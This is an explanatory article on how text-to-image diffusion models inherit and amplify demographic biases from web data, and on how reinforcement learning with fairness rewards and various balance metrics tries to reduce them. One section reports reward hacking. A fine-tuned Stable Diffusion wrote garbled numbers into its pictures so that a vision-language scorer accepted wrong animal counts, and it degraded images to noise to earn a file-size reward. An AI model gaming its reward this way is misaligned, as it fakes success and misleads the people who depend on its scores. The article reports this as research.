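# Training text-to-image diffusion models with fairness rewards to reduce biases learned from web data

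## What biases do image generators take from web data?

Text-to-image diffusion models produce pictures from written descriptions. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and similar models learned to do this from enormous collections of captioned pictures on the web, and their output repeats the web's imbalances. For example, a request for "a portrait of a dentist" may bring up mostly light-skinned people. Since 2023 researchers have tried to correct these imbalances by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. One kind of fine-tuning trains the model to increase a reward, a number computed from the model's own images. A fairness reward rises as the mix of genders, ages or skin tones in a set of images gets closer to a chosen target.

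### How a diffusion model turns words into pictures

During training, software adds random noise to existing pictures, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to make them unrecognizable, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates how much to remove, the program removes a portion, and the cycle repeats until the picture is clean. Early versions needed about a thousand steps, while later ones can work with 20. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so a single prompt can produce a distribution of pictures, and bias is a property of that distribution. One picture of a male engineer is very little evidence of bias, but 500 pictures of engineers with 50 women among them are much stronger evidence.

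Text-to-image models learn from image-caption pairs. Each pair is a picture from a web page and the text that accompanied it, usually the "alt text" that describes an image to people who cannot see it. The best-known public collections come from LAION, a non-profit organization. LAION-400M holds about 400 million pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and LAION-5B holds several billion. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on the English part of LAION-5B, about 2.3 billion pairs. During training, the network receives each caption with a noisy version of its picture, and so learns which pictures tend to go with which words. When it generates an image, it receives the user's prompt instead of a caption.

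Most systems then strengthen the prompt's effect with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation of Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, the guided prediction is

s(x, prompt) + w · [s(x, prompt) − s(x, empty)],

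where x is the noisy picture, s is the network's prediction and w is the guidance scale, which the user can set. A higher w gives pictures that match the prompt more closely and resemble one another more.

### How a skew arises without intent

A neutral prompt doesn't specify gender, race, age or skin tone, but a picture of a face shows all of them, so the model chooses whatever was common among training pictures with similar captions. This produces representational bias, a systematic skew in who or what appears, or in which role, when the prompt doesn't specify it.

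*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) sampled about a million links from the dataset, recovered 464,161 images and ran two face-analysis programs, FairFace and DeepFace, on the 79,902 usable faces. Both programs classified 50 to 60 percent of the faces as White and found a large surplus of adults between 20 and 39. Both also found more men than women, but FairFace estimated that 57 to 61 percent of the faces were male, while DeepFace estimated more than 70 percent. This wide gap on the same faces matters because fairness rewards rely on programs of this kind.

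The women in that sample are also disproportionately young and the men disproportionately older, and angry faces are male more often than chance would predict. These associations matter as much as the raw totals because prompts usually describe a person in some role or mood. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured them across a whole dataset, using automatic classifiers to label close to 200 million people. About 42 percent appear to be men and 35 percent women. White people are the largest group at roughly 28 percent, four times the next largest, although the classifier failed to assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of the people. Among pictures whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, the share of people who look Middle Eastern is about three times its usual level, and the share who look Black is about one and a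 half times its usual level.

Captions add further distortion because people tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what they take for granted. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, collected LAION captions that mention one of 62 occupations and found explicit gender information in 59.5 percent of them. Captions gave the gender for 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male mechanics. Captions that use "mechanic" without a gender therefore mostly accompany pictures of men, and a neutral prompt looks just like those captions. This bias can arise without the people who write the alt text or train the model intending it.

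Girrbach and colleagues used their LAION-400M labels to test how much of a model's gender skew the counts of men and women in web data can explain. For each of many words for social roles and traits, they found the pictures whose captions contain the word, kept those that show only men or only women, and computed the share of women. They then generated 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A linear fit from the share of women in LAION-400M to the share in the generated pictures explains 63 to 64 percent of the variation between words, with a correlation of 0.80. This is the best evidence so far that the skew comes from the data, although Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, which are probably similar to LAION-400M. The test was inconclusive for race because too few captions link these words to people who are not white.

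### Inheriting a skew and amplifying it

A good linear fit does not show whether a model exaggerates the imbalances in its data, because a model that doubled every imbalance would also fit a line. Researchers therefore distinguish between inheriting a skew, where the generated pictures repeat the proportions of the training data, and amplifying it, where the pictures are more lopsided than the data. Inherited skew can be fixed by balancing the data, but amplified skew might also require changes to the training or generation process.

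Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification for an occupation as

|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Their example is the engineer. Women make up 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 percent of those from Stable Diffusion, which gives 40 − 25 = 15 points of amplification. But the 25 percent is an average of two quite different groups. Where the caption gives a gender, 40 percent of the engineers are women; where it gives none, 10 percent are. The prompt gave none either. Measured against the captions it resembles, the model amplified nothing.

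They repeated the comparison for all 62 occupations, with 500 pictures for each of four prompt templates, and narrowed the gap in wording between captions and prompts in several ways. These are the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Basis of comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
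| Captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions without gender words | 2.05 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears once the texts are comparable. The 0.68 in the table somewhat understates the amplification, because many of those captions name a gender and the model followed them 98 percent of the time. For neutral prompts, 2.05 is the better measure. For two of the four templates, the 4.35-point comparison still left an amplification that chance is unlikely to explain. The result also offers little reassurance to users, who do not write prompts in the style of alt text. Only one in ten of the people generated for the prompt "engineer" is a woman, however researchers divide up the cause.

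Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, consider the earlier evidence on amplification inconclusive. For a cleaner test, they trained generators that use no prompts or guidance on celebrity faces and on fashion photographs whose attributes people had already labeled. They then compared how often each attribute appears in the data and in the output. The average shift was less than one percentage point for clear-cut attributes and 3 to 5 points for attributes that lie on a spectrum. The size of the larger shift was sensitive to where the labeling program drew the line between yes and no. A diffusion model without prompts or guidance therefore seems to copy its data rather closely.

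Guidance is a more likely cause of amplified bias. Roos and colleagues trained a model on face pictures in which nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men. The same trained network produced output that was less skewed than the data with weak guidance and few denoising steps, but more skewed than the data with strong guidance. When only the number of steps varied, Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave the stereotypical gender for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" between 94.9 and 98.7 percent of the time. They conclude that it makes little sense to treat a model's bias as a fixed quantity.

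Guidance also affects men and women unevenly. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared pictures generated at low and high guidance for 25 occupations, each worded four ways. On FLUX.2, a recent model, stronger guidance raised the share of the real-world majority gender in 96.2 percent of the cases where that majority is male, but in only 39.6 percent of the cases where it is female. On Stable Diffusion 3 the gap was much smaller, 75.0 versus 70.8 percent. Their explanation is that the model's pictures for an empty prompt skew female, so guidance, which pushes away from the empty-prompt prediction in the formula above, pushes toward men. Shifting the empty prompt in the male direction reduced the asymmetry on both models, which supports this explanation but does not fully confirm it.

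### What current generators produce

Much of the public debate compares generated images with the real world rather than with the training data. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues drew attention to stereotypes in Stable Diffusion by comparing its images with real-world statistics, and Luccioni and colleagues documented how the apparent demographics of the people pictured change with the occupation in the prompt. Comparing images with society shows how what users get differs from the real world, but, as Roos and colleagues point out, it cannot show whether a model amplified the biases in its training data or only copied them.

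*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz et al., 2025) is the largest such audit. It used 3,217 neutral prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations, and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five models from the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 families. The analysis covers the 2,293,295 images left after removing those with no identifiable person or with both men and women. Women appear in about 88 percent of the images of baby care, 24 percent of those about making money and 3 percent of those of mowing. Images of places show mostly men, with women in only 7 percent of those of car-related places. Women appear in 96 percent of the images of nursing jobs, while almost all the installers are men.

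The pictures for 365 of the occupations could be compared with US workforce figures. The models exaggerated the male majority in roughly 80 to 90 percent of the occupations where most workers are men. Where most workers are women, they exaggerated the female majority in fewer occupations, from about 41 percent for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 63 percent for FLUX Schnell. Besides pushing many occupations toward their stereotypes, the models therefore have a general bias toward men, which fits both what Kim and colleagues found about guidance and the surplus of men in LAION.

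Commercial systems are also skewed, though not always in the same direction. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used four neutral prompts to generate 3,200 photorealistic images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. More than 96 percent of the people had light skin by the audit's measure, but Gemini favored women while GPT Image favored men. Four prompts are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that a general surplus of men on the web does not by itself determine the gender balance of a finished product's images.

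### Beyond gender and skin tone

A prompt can leave more than people's demographics unspecified. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) sorts earlier research into gender, skin tone and geo-cultural bias (bias concerning places and cultures). Seshadri and colleagues accidentally found an example of geo-cultural bias. LAION captions with the word "president" refer to heads of companies, clubs and sports federations, but when prompted with "a photo of the face of a president", Stable Diffusion tends to draw the leader of a country, often the United States.

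Girrbach and colleagues generated descriptions of individual people in LAION-400M. In these descriptions, men who look Middle Eastern are associated with weapons and the military, and people who look Southeast Asian with markets and food. White people are associated with topics not tied to a particular place, such as health, pregnancy and flowers. A model that learned these patterns could generate a perfectly balanced demographic mix of dentists and still treat Western surroundings as the norm.

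Nearly all of the work on fairness rewards concerns gender, race, age and skin tone, partly because programs can estimate those from a face. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers gender, age and race because previous research had examined them most often and resources were limited.

Rebalancing billions of image-text pairs and retraining from scratch is expensive, and it would leave the effects of guidance in place. A reward is computed only from finished images, so it can in principle penalize a skew whether it came from the captions, the guidance or how often each group appears in the data. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024), from a team mostly at Pinterest, traces the biases of diffusion models to web-scale image-text pairs and proposes to reduce them with a reward for diversity of skin tone. But the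 models learn these associations from billions of examples, and fine-tuning is brief by comparison, so it is unclear whether a reward can correct them.

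## How can a reward change what a diffusion model generates?

Ordinary training compares each of the network's noise predictions with the correct answer. A reward only scores the finished picture, so it doesn't show which predictions should have been different. Reinforcement learning handles this by trial and error. The model generates pictures, a program scores them, and an update to the network makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some other methods propagate the reward's gradient backward through the denoising steps, but they need a lot of memory and a differentiable reward.

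### Denoising as a chain of decisions

An update that makes a picture more likely has to use the picture's probability, which is impractical to calculate for a diffusion model. Countless sequences of denoising steps can end in the same picture, and their probabilities would all have to be added together. One early method, reward-weighted regression, avoids this calculation by repeating ordinary training on the model's own pictures, with more weight on those with higher rewards. It optimizes the reward only approximately, because ordinary training uses a bound on a picture's probability instead of the exact value.

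*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) works with the individual steps of generation. At each step, the network predicts the average of the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the sampler adds a small amount of random noise with known variance. The next picture therefore follows a normal distribution around the prediction, so its probability is easy to compute exactly.

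Denoising is a chain of decisions, which reinforcement learning was built to handle. The state is the prompt c, the time step t and the current noisy picture xₜ. The action is the next picture, xₜ₋₁. The policy, the rule that gives each action its probability, is the diffusion model itself, written p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c). The reward r(x₀, c) is given only for the finished picture x₀, and the reward for every earlier step is zero. If a model generates a portrait of a dentist in 50 denoising steps, this single reward can't be used on its own to identify which of the 50 decisions made the dentist a man.

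### Turning rewards into updates

The aim is to raise J, the average reward over the prompts and over the pictures that the model generates for them. Black and colleagues call their method denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. Its simplest version uses a classic policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights:

∇J = average of [ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ].

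Here ∇ log p is the direction of change in the weights that most increases the probability of the step the sampler took. The formula adds up these directions over all the steps used to generate a picture and multiplies the total by the picture's reward. Over many pictures, the changes from high-reward pictures outweigh the others.

Since the reward is used only as a multiplier, it can come from any program that returns a number. This suits fairness rewards, because a count of men and women changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The drawback is that every step in generating a picture receives the same multiplier, whether or not it influenced the result. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* is one of the 2026 attempts to assign credit more precisely across steps.

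Raw rewards make poor multipliers. If every picture scores between 7 and 8, every update pushes all of them up, and the useful difference of one point nearly disappears. Researchers therefore replace the reward with the advantage,

A = (reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards,

where the spread is the standard deviation. Pictures above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. The methods differ in which average they use. DDPO keeps a running average for each prompt, which works for a few hundred prompts. Zhang and colleagues, who trained on millions, used the average of each training batch instead. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates a group of pictures for one prompt and the program compares them only with one another.

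Dividing by the spread can magnify meaningless differences between rewards. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of four pictures. The rewards are 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 in one group, and 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 in the other. Both groups yield the same advantages, from −1.342 to 1.342, although the tiny differences in the second may be only noise in the scoring program. A fairness reward that depends on an unreliable face classifier carries the same risk.

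Generating pictures is slow, so it pays to use each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the pictures come from a slightly outdated model. The standard correction multiplies the advantage by a ratio ρ, the step's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the picture. Training then raises

min[ ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ],

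where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. For a picture with a positive advantage, pushing ρ above 1 + ε brings no further gain; for one with a negative advantage, neither does pushing it below 1 − ε. DDPO generated 256 pictures per round, made four updates with them, and set ε to 0.0001, far below what is usual in other uses of reinforcement learning.

The updates must also account for guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction made with the prompt, results deteriorated after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance miscalibrated, and solved this by holding the guidance scale constant and training the guided prediction as a whole. This kind of fine-tuning can therefore offset a skew that guidance adds, but the model is trained at only one guidance scale, and a user who chooses another may get a different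 mix of people.

### What DDPO learned, and what it exploited

Black and colleagues tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4, partly with rewards for qualities that no prompt could express. When they rewarded small file sizes, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. In another test, the vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The original model never succeeded with some of the prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on such a prompt alone would have provided almost no useful signal, but the model improved on it when trained on the other prompts too. Training on 45 animals and three activities also improved pictures of new animals and of new activities such as taking an exam. This transfer is important for fairness training, which cannot include every occupation that a user might ask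 for.

The same experiments produced clear cases of reward hacking. When prompted for a certain number of animals, the model learned to write a garbled version of the number into the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA scored these pictures as if the count were right. A reward for large files eventually turned the pictures into pure noise. Nearly all the pictures in the prompt-matching test became more like cartoons, although the reward did not directly favor that style. Clipping does not prevent these changes, because it limits how much the model changes in one round but not over hundreds of rounds. Black and colleagues instead inspected the results and chose the last version of the model from before the pictures got worse.

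### Two brakes on drift

One automatic way to limit the effect of reward training is to continue the original training alongside it. After each round of reward updates, Zhang and colleagues take a step of ordinary denoising training on image-text pairs from the pretraining data. In effect, training raises J − λL, where L is the ordinary denoising error and λ sets the strength of the limit. Their printed formula has a plus sign, presumably by mistake, since that would reward bad denoising.

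The more common brake is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q, KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they separate. Training then raises

average reward − β · KL(fine-tuned model ‖ original model),

and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed this version in *DPOK* at the same time as DDPO. Ideally the penalty would compare the two models' finished pictures, but that again requires probabilities nobody can calculate. They proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual steps is never smaller than the divergence between the finished pictures, so they penalized the sum. Without the penalty, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on "A green colored rabbit" produced some pictures with oversaturated colors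 and unnatural shapes. The penalty kept both the reward and a separate measure of visual appeal high.

Their reward came from ImageReward, a preference reward model, which is trained on human judgments of pictures to predict how much people would like a new one. In one small test, they used it to counter a bias from web data. Given the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After fine-tuning on this one prompt, it drew flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. So a reward can overturn an association that a model picked up from the web, at least for the prompt used in training. A model that draws only men for "mechanic" has a similar fault, although a single picture of a male mechanic is not a mistake in the way that each whiskey picture is.

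Continued pretraining keeps the model close to the web pictures, and the KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. Both therefore help preserve not only the picture quality but also the skew that fairness training is meant to reduce.

### Why flow models need added randomness

DDPO and DPOK were designed for samplers that add a little randomness at every step. Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are flow models, which usually follow a fixed path from noise to picture, so only the starting noise is random. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this blocks the training described above. The ratio ρ requires the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation to calculate for a fixed path. Trial and error also requires variety, and a sampler with no randomness after the start explores too little.

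Their solution changes the sampler and leaves the network as it is. If v is the flow model's predicted direction at time t, where t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture), the fixed path follows dx = v dt. Flow-GRPO replaces it with

dx = [ v + (σ²/2t) · (x + (1 − t)v) ] dt + σ dw,

where dw is fresh random noise and σ sets its strength. The expression x + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise that the picture started from. Each step thus removes somewhat more of the estimated noise than before and adds new noise to make up for it. With small enough steps, the distribution of pictures at every time t stays the same, so the change of sampler should not by itself alter the mix of men and women.

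The reward rose slowly at a low noise setting of 0.1 and faster as the setting was raised to 0.7. Much higher settings ruined the pictures, so they earned no reward and training failed. Liu and colleagues also cut the denoising steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. This shortcut is riskier for fairness rewards. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* that pictures made in 10 steps can be so poor that face detectors find no face, and Roos and colleagues showed that the number of steps can itself shift a model's bias.

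Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 95 percent on GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the right objects in the right number, color and position. It also provided good evidence on whether the KL penalty helps, which had been in doubt. Black and colleagues had cited earlier work suggesting that the penalty might work no better than stopping training early, and their own method, which didn't use the penalty, scored higher than DPOK. Liu and colleagues reached 95 percent both with and without the penalty, but an automatic rating of picture quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. Training took longer with the penalty. When the reward was a human-preference score, leaving out the penalty reduced the variety of the pictures instead of their quality.

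Later methods mostly refine this approach. *AdaGRPO* (2026) still uses the randomized sampler, group averages, clipping and a KL term, while *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) trains flow models without converting the sampler to a randomized one.

### A derivation: what a fixed bonus does to different prompts

In the roses test, a reward could score each picture separately. But a gender skew is in the proportions across many pictures, and Zhang and colleagues note that rewarding pictures individually is insufficient for this kind of goal. Suppose the reward nevertheless gives a fixed bonus for every picture of a woman. A standard formula for training with a KL penalty gives the result.

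Let p₀(x) be the original model's probability of generating picture x, and r(x) its reward. The distribution that maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence is

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *DreOPD* (2026) gives a short proof. For any distribution p, the quantity that training raises can be rewritten as β log Z − β · KL(p‖p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique best choice.

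Now let the reward be b for a picture of a woman and 0 for a picture of a man. The formula multiplies the probability of every picture of a woman by exp(b/β) and that of every picture of a man by 1, before dividing both by Z. In the ratio between the two groups Z cancels, which leaves

new odds of a woman = old odds × exp(b/β).

If a prompt gives 75 percent men and 25 percent women, the odds of a woman are 1 to 3. Equal shares require multiplying those odds by 3, so the bonus b must be β ln 3, or about 1.10β. But the same bonus triples the odds for every other prompt, so a prompt that already gave equal shares ends up with 25 percent men and 75 percent women. The table adds two more cases, chosen to match the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers (10 percent) and nursing jobs (96 percent).

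| Women before | Women after a bonus of 1.10β | Bonus needed for equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2.20β |
| 25% | 50% | 1.10β |
| 50% | 75% | 0 |
| 96% | 99% | −3.18β |

The bonus is too small for the engineers and has the wrong sign for the nurses. In principle, a separate bonus for each prompt would solve the problem. If q is the original share of women, the right bonus is β ln[(1 − q)/q]. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward of this type for a simple distribution with two peaks. The reward is positive where the original model gives too little probability and negative where it gives too much. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that the reward, the original model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target distribution.

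For a text-to-image model, this means measuring q for every prompt before training. With 16 pictures per prompt and a true share of 25 percent, the standard error of the estimate is about 11 percentage points. With 500 pictures it is about 2 points, but a million prompts would then require half a billion pictures.

Removing the penalty makes the imbalance worse, because nothing then offsets the bonus and the distribution with the highest expected reward contains only women. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show that, under idealized learning, the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards, so a constant bonus keeps pushing the odds in one direction. Stopping early doesn't fix this for every prompt, because a prompt that starts with equal shares of women and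 men becomes unbalanced as soon as training begins.

The problem remains with GRPO's normalization, though the calculation changes. In a group where a share q of the pictures show women, each picture of a woman gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each picture of a man gets −√(q/(1 − q)), whatever the size of the bonus. If 4 of 16 pictures show women, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If 8 of 16 do, they are 1 and −1, so the update still favors women when the group is balanced.

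The exponential formula also assumes a penalty on finished pictures, whereas DPOK and Flow-GRPO apply theirs along the denoising path. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a path penalty does not lead exactly to p*, because training cannot change the distribution of the starting noise. In the extreme case of a sampler without added randomness, the starting noise fully determines the picture, and fine-tuning in the paper's formulation has no effect. In general, the formula for the odds holds separately for each starting noise, and the average over all of them moves less than in the table. The paper proposes a noise schedule that makes the finished picture independent of the starting noise. This schedule adds a lot of noise in the early steps, which *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) considers a practical drawback.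 Without such a schedule, the right bonus depends on more than the original share of women.

Experiments by Onoda and colleagues agree with the derivation. They first used a toy model that generated samples from nine categories in unequal proportions. Rewarding one category concentrated the samples in that category. Rewarding all nine equally would not help, because each sample belongs to exactly one category and would earn the same reward. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with scores for five perceived-race categories, scoring each image on its own. On 200 occupation prompts not used in training, they measured the Fairness Score, which is 1 when all groups have equal shares. The score went from 0.494 to 0.521 when measured with the classifier FairFace, and from 0.286 to 0.285 when measured with a vision-language model.

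Using a reward computed on a set of pictures does not require knowing the model's original shares of men and women. If a prompt produces 12 men and 4 women, a reward for balance rises when a woman replaces a man. With 4 men and 12 women, it rises when a man replaces a woman, and at 8 and 8 any change in the shares lowers it. The reward therefore pushes every prompt toward equal shares, provided that all the pictures in a set come from the same prompt. In a mixed set, male engineers and female nurses could cancel out. A strong KL penalty can also stop the model before it reaches equal shares.

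## How is fairness turned into a score?

A reward for balance gives a whole set of images a single score. Researchers first choose an attribute, such as gender, and divide it into categories. The diffusion model then generates a set of images for a neutral prompt. An attribute classifier, a program that predicts perceived gender, race, age or skin tone from a picture, assigns each image to a category. Finally, a formula calculates the score by comparing each category's share of the set with its share in the target distribution. The score can serve as a reward during training or as a test result afterwards.

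Researchers define fairness in different ways. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026), a review of the research, found three kinds of goal: equal shares for every group, shares that match real-world statistics, and equal image quality for every group. *BiasIG* (2026), for example, scores models against real-world shares. The measures described below all assume that equal shares are the goal, though that choice is disputed.

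### From pictures to shares

What counts as "equal shares" depends on the categories, so a set of images can be balanced under one scheme and skewed under another. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) merges race categories that classifiers struggled to tell apart, leaving four: Asian, Black, Indian, and one group for White, Middle Eastern and Latino people. In a balanced set, that last group as a whole gets a quarter of the images. Onoda and colleagues use five categories, in which White and Latino people get a fifth each and Middle Eastern people have no category. Chen and colleagues also use five, but put Middle Eastern and Latino people together under "Others", and acknowledge that this may hide biases against either group.

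Age has no natural categories. Chen and colleagues divide it at 30 and 60, so a perfectly balanced model would show people aged 60 or over in a third of its pictures.

If a picture contains several faces, Shen and colleagues classify the largest. When computing shares with FairFace, Onoda and colleagues leave out pictures in which their detector finds no face. Most of these studies give each picture a single label, but *FairGen* (2024) averages the classifier's probabilities, so a face with a 60 percent probability of being male counts as 0.6 of a man and 0.4 of a woman. This keeps information that a single label discards, but 16 androgynous faces, each with a 50 percent probability of being male, would count as perfect gender balance. Classifiers also make mistakes, which affect every measure.

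### Four measures

Suppose a model generates 16 portraits of dentists and the classifier sorts them into four skin-tone groups of 12, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, and the target for each group is 0.25. In the formulas, K is the number of groups and pₖ is the share of group k.

The parity distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the observed shares and equal shares:

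parity distance = √[ Σₖ (pₖ − 1/K)² ].

In this example, the distance is √(0.5² + 0.125² + 0.1875² + 0.1875²), or about 0.58. Zhang and colleagues call this measure statistical parity and use its negative as their reward. This set would score −0.58, and a set with four pictures in each group would score 0, the maximum. Before any fairness training, Stable Diffusion 2 had a parity distance of 0.556 on their occupation portraits, so the example is not extreme. The distance also works with other targets. *FairGen*'s targets include 20 percent men and 80 percent women.

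The average pairwise gap, from Shen and colleagues, compares the groups with one another:

pairwise gap = Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / [K(K − 1)/2],

where the sum covers every pair of groups once. Four groups make six pairs. In the example their gaps are 0.625, 0.6875, 0.6875, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0, and the average is 0.35. *LightFair* (2025) uses the same measure and adds a second one for differences in how well the pictures of each group match the prompt, because a model could show all groups equally often but draw some of them worse.

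Onoda and colleagues use the Fairness Score, which they take from Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*:

Fairness Score = 1 − Σₖ |pₖ − 1/K| / [2(1 − 1/K)].

The formula counts how many pictures would have to change groups to make the groups equal. In the example, 8 of the 12 pictures in the largest group would have to move. In the worst case, with all 16 pictures in one group, 12 would have to move. The example's score is therefore 1 − 8/12, or 0.33.

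Chen and colleagues use normalized entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict the group of the next picture:

normalized entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ / log K,

where an empty group adds nothing to the sum. If all the pictures belong to one group, the next picture is completely predictable and the score is 0. With equal shares it is 1. The example scores 0.59.

The table compares the four measures on sets of 16 pictures. All values are calculated from the formulas, and the last row assumes a classifier that makes no mistakes.

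| Pictures in each of four groups | Parity distance | Pairwise gap | Fairness Score | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 / 2 / 1 / 1 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 8 / 8 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 / 4 / 4 / 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfectly balanced generator, average over many sets | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Parity distance and pairwise gap rate the second row, with one dominant group and three small ones, as slightly worse than the third, with two equal groups and two that never appear. Entropy reverses that order, and the Fairness Score is the same for both because 8 pictures have to move in either case. Chen and colleagues chose entropy because it falls most steeply as a group is about to vanish, whereas measures based on plain differences treat the loss of a group's last few pictures like any other change of the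 same size.

In other cases, entropy can be high even though the split is clearly uneven. A split of three men to one woman has a normalized entropy of 0.81 but a Fairness Score of 0.50. Neither number shows which gender is in the majority.

Pairwise gaps are hard to compare across different numbers of groups because the largest possible gap for K groups is 2/K, which is 1 for two groups, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for eight. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Shen and colleagues measured gaps of 0.67 for gender, 0.42 for race and 0.21 for the eight combinations of the two. Gender is the least skewed of the three relative to its maximum, at 67 percent compared with 84 percent for the other two, even though its raw gap is the largest. The Fairness Score and normalized entropy avoid this problem because both range from 0 to 1 for any number of groups.

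### How much is chance?

Even if each group has a one in four chance of appearing in each picture, a set of 16 pictures will contain exactly four of each group only 1.5 percent of the time. This is why the balanced generator in the table has an average parity distance of 0.20 instead of 0. Its distance also varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Replacing one of the 12 pictures in the dentist example with one from a group that had only one picture reduces the distance by a similar amount, from 0.58 to 0.51. Chance can therefore change a set's reward as much as a real one-picture improvement, so training has to average over many sets.

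The distance expected by chance shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures, so it is about 0.08 for sets of 100. Shen and colleagues used 60 pictures per prompt to measure gender, 80 for race and 160 for the combinations. At those sizes, a perfectly balanced model would still have average gaps of about 0.10 for gender, 0.06 for race and 0.03 for the combinations. Their model trained on both attributes scored 0.16, 0.09 and 0.06 respectively, which is closer to the best achievable result than a comparison with zero would suggest.

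Few studies account for chance or specify how much imbalance is acceptable. Smith and colleagues distinguish between target fairness, which measures how far a model is from an ideal, and threshold fairness, which also sets a limit the model must meet. They found that most of the research uses only target fairness, and they name only two works as the clearest examples of threshold fairness. Without a threshold, it is hard to judge whether 16 pictures split 7/4/3/2 among four groups are too uneven. Their parity distance is 0.23, but a perfectly balanced generator would produce sets at least as uneven about 40 percent of the time.

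### Balance within a prompt and across prompts

Researchers can reduce the effect of chance by pooling images from many prompts. Onoda and colleagues generate 16 images for each of 200 occupations and compute one Fairness Score from all 3,200, excluding any the classifier cannot use. Shen and colleagues compute the gap for each prompt and then average the gaps. The two methods can give very different scores, because male engineers and female nurses cancel out in a pooled score.

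In tests by Onoda and colleagues, 65 percent of FLUX.1-dev's pictures across 200 occupations showed men, a moderate skew. But only 52 percent of the occupations had both a man and a woman among their 16 pictures, so for nearly half the occupations the model drew 16 people of the same gender. If every picture had a 65 percent chance of showing a man, whatever the occupation, about 99.9 percent of occupations would include both genders.

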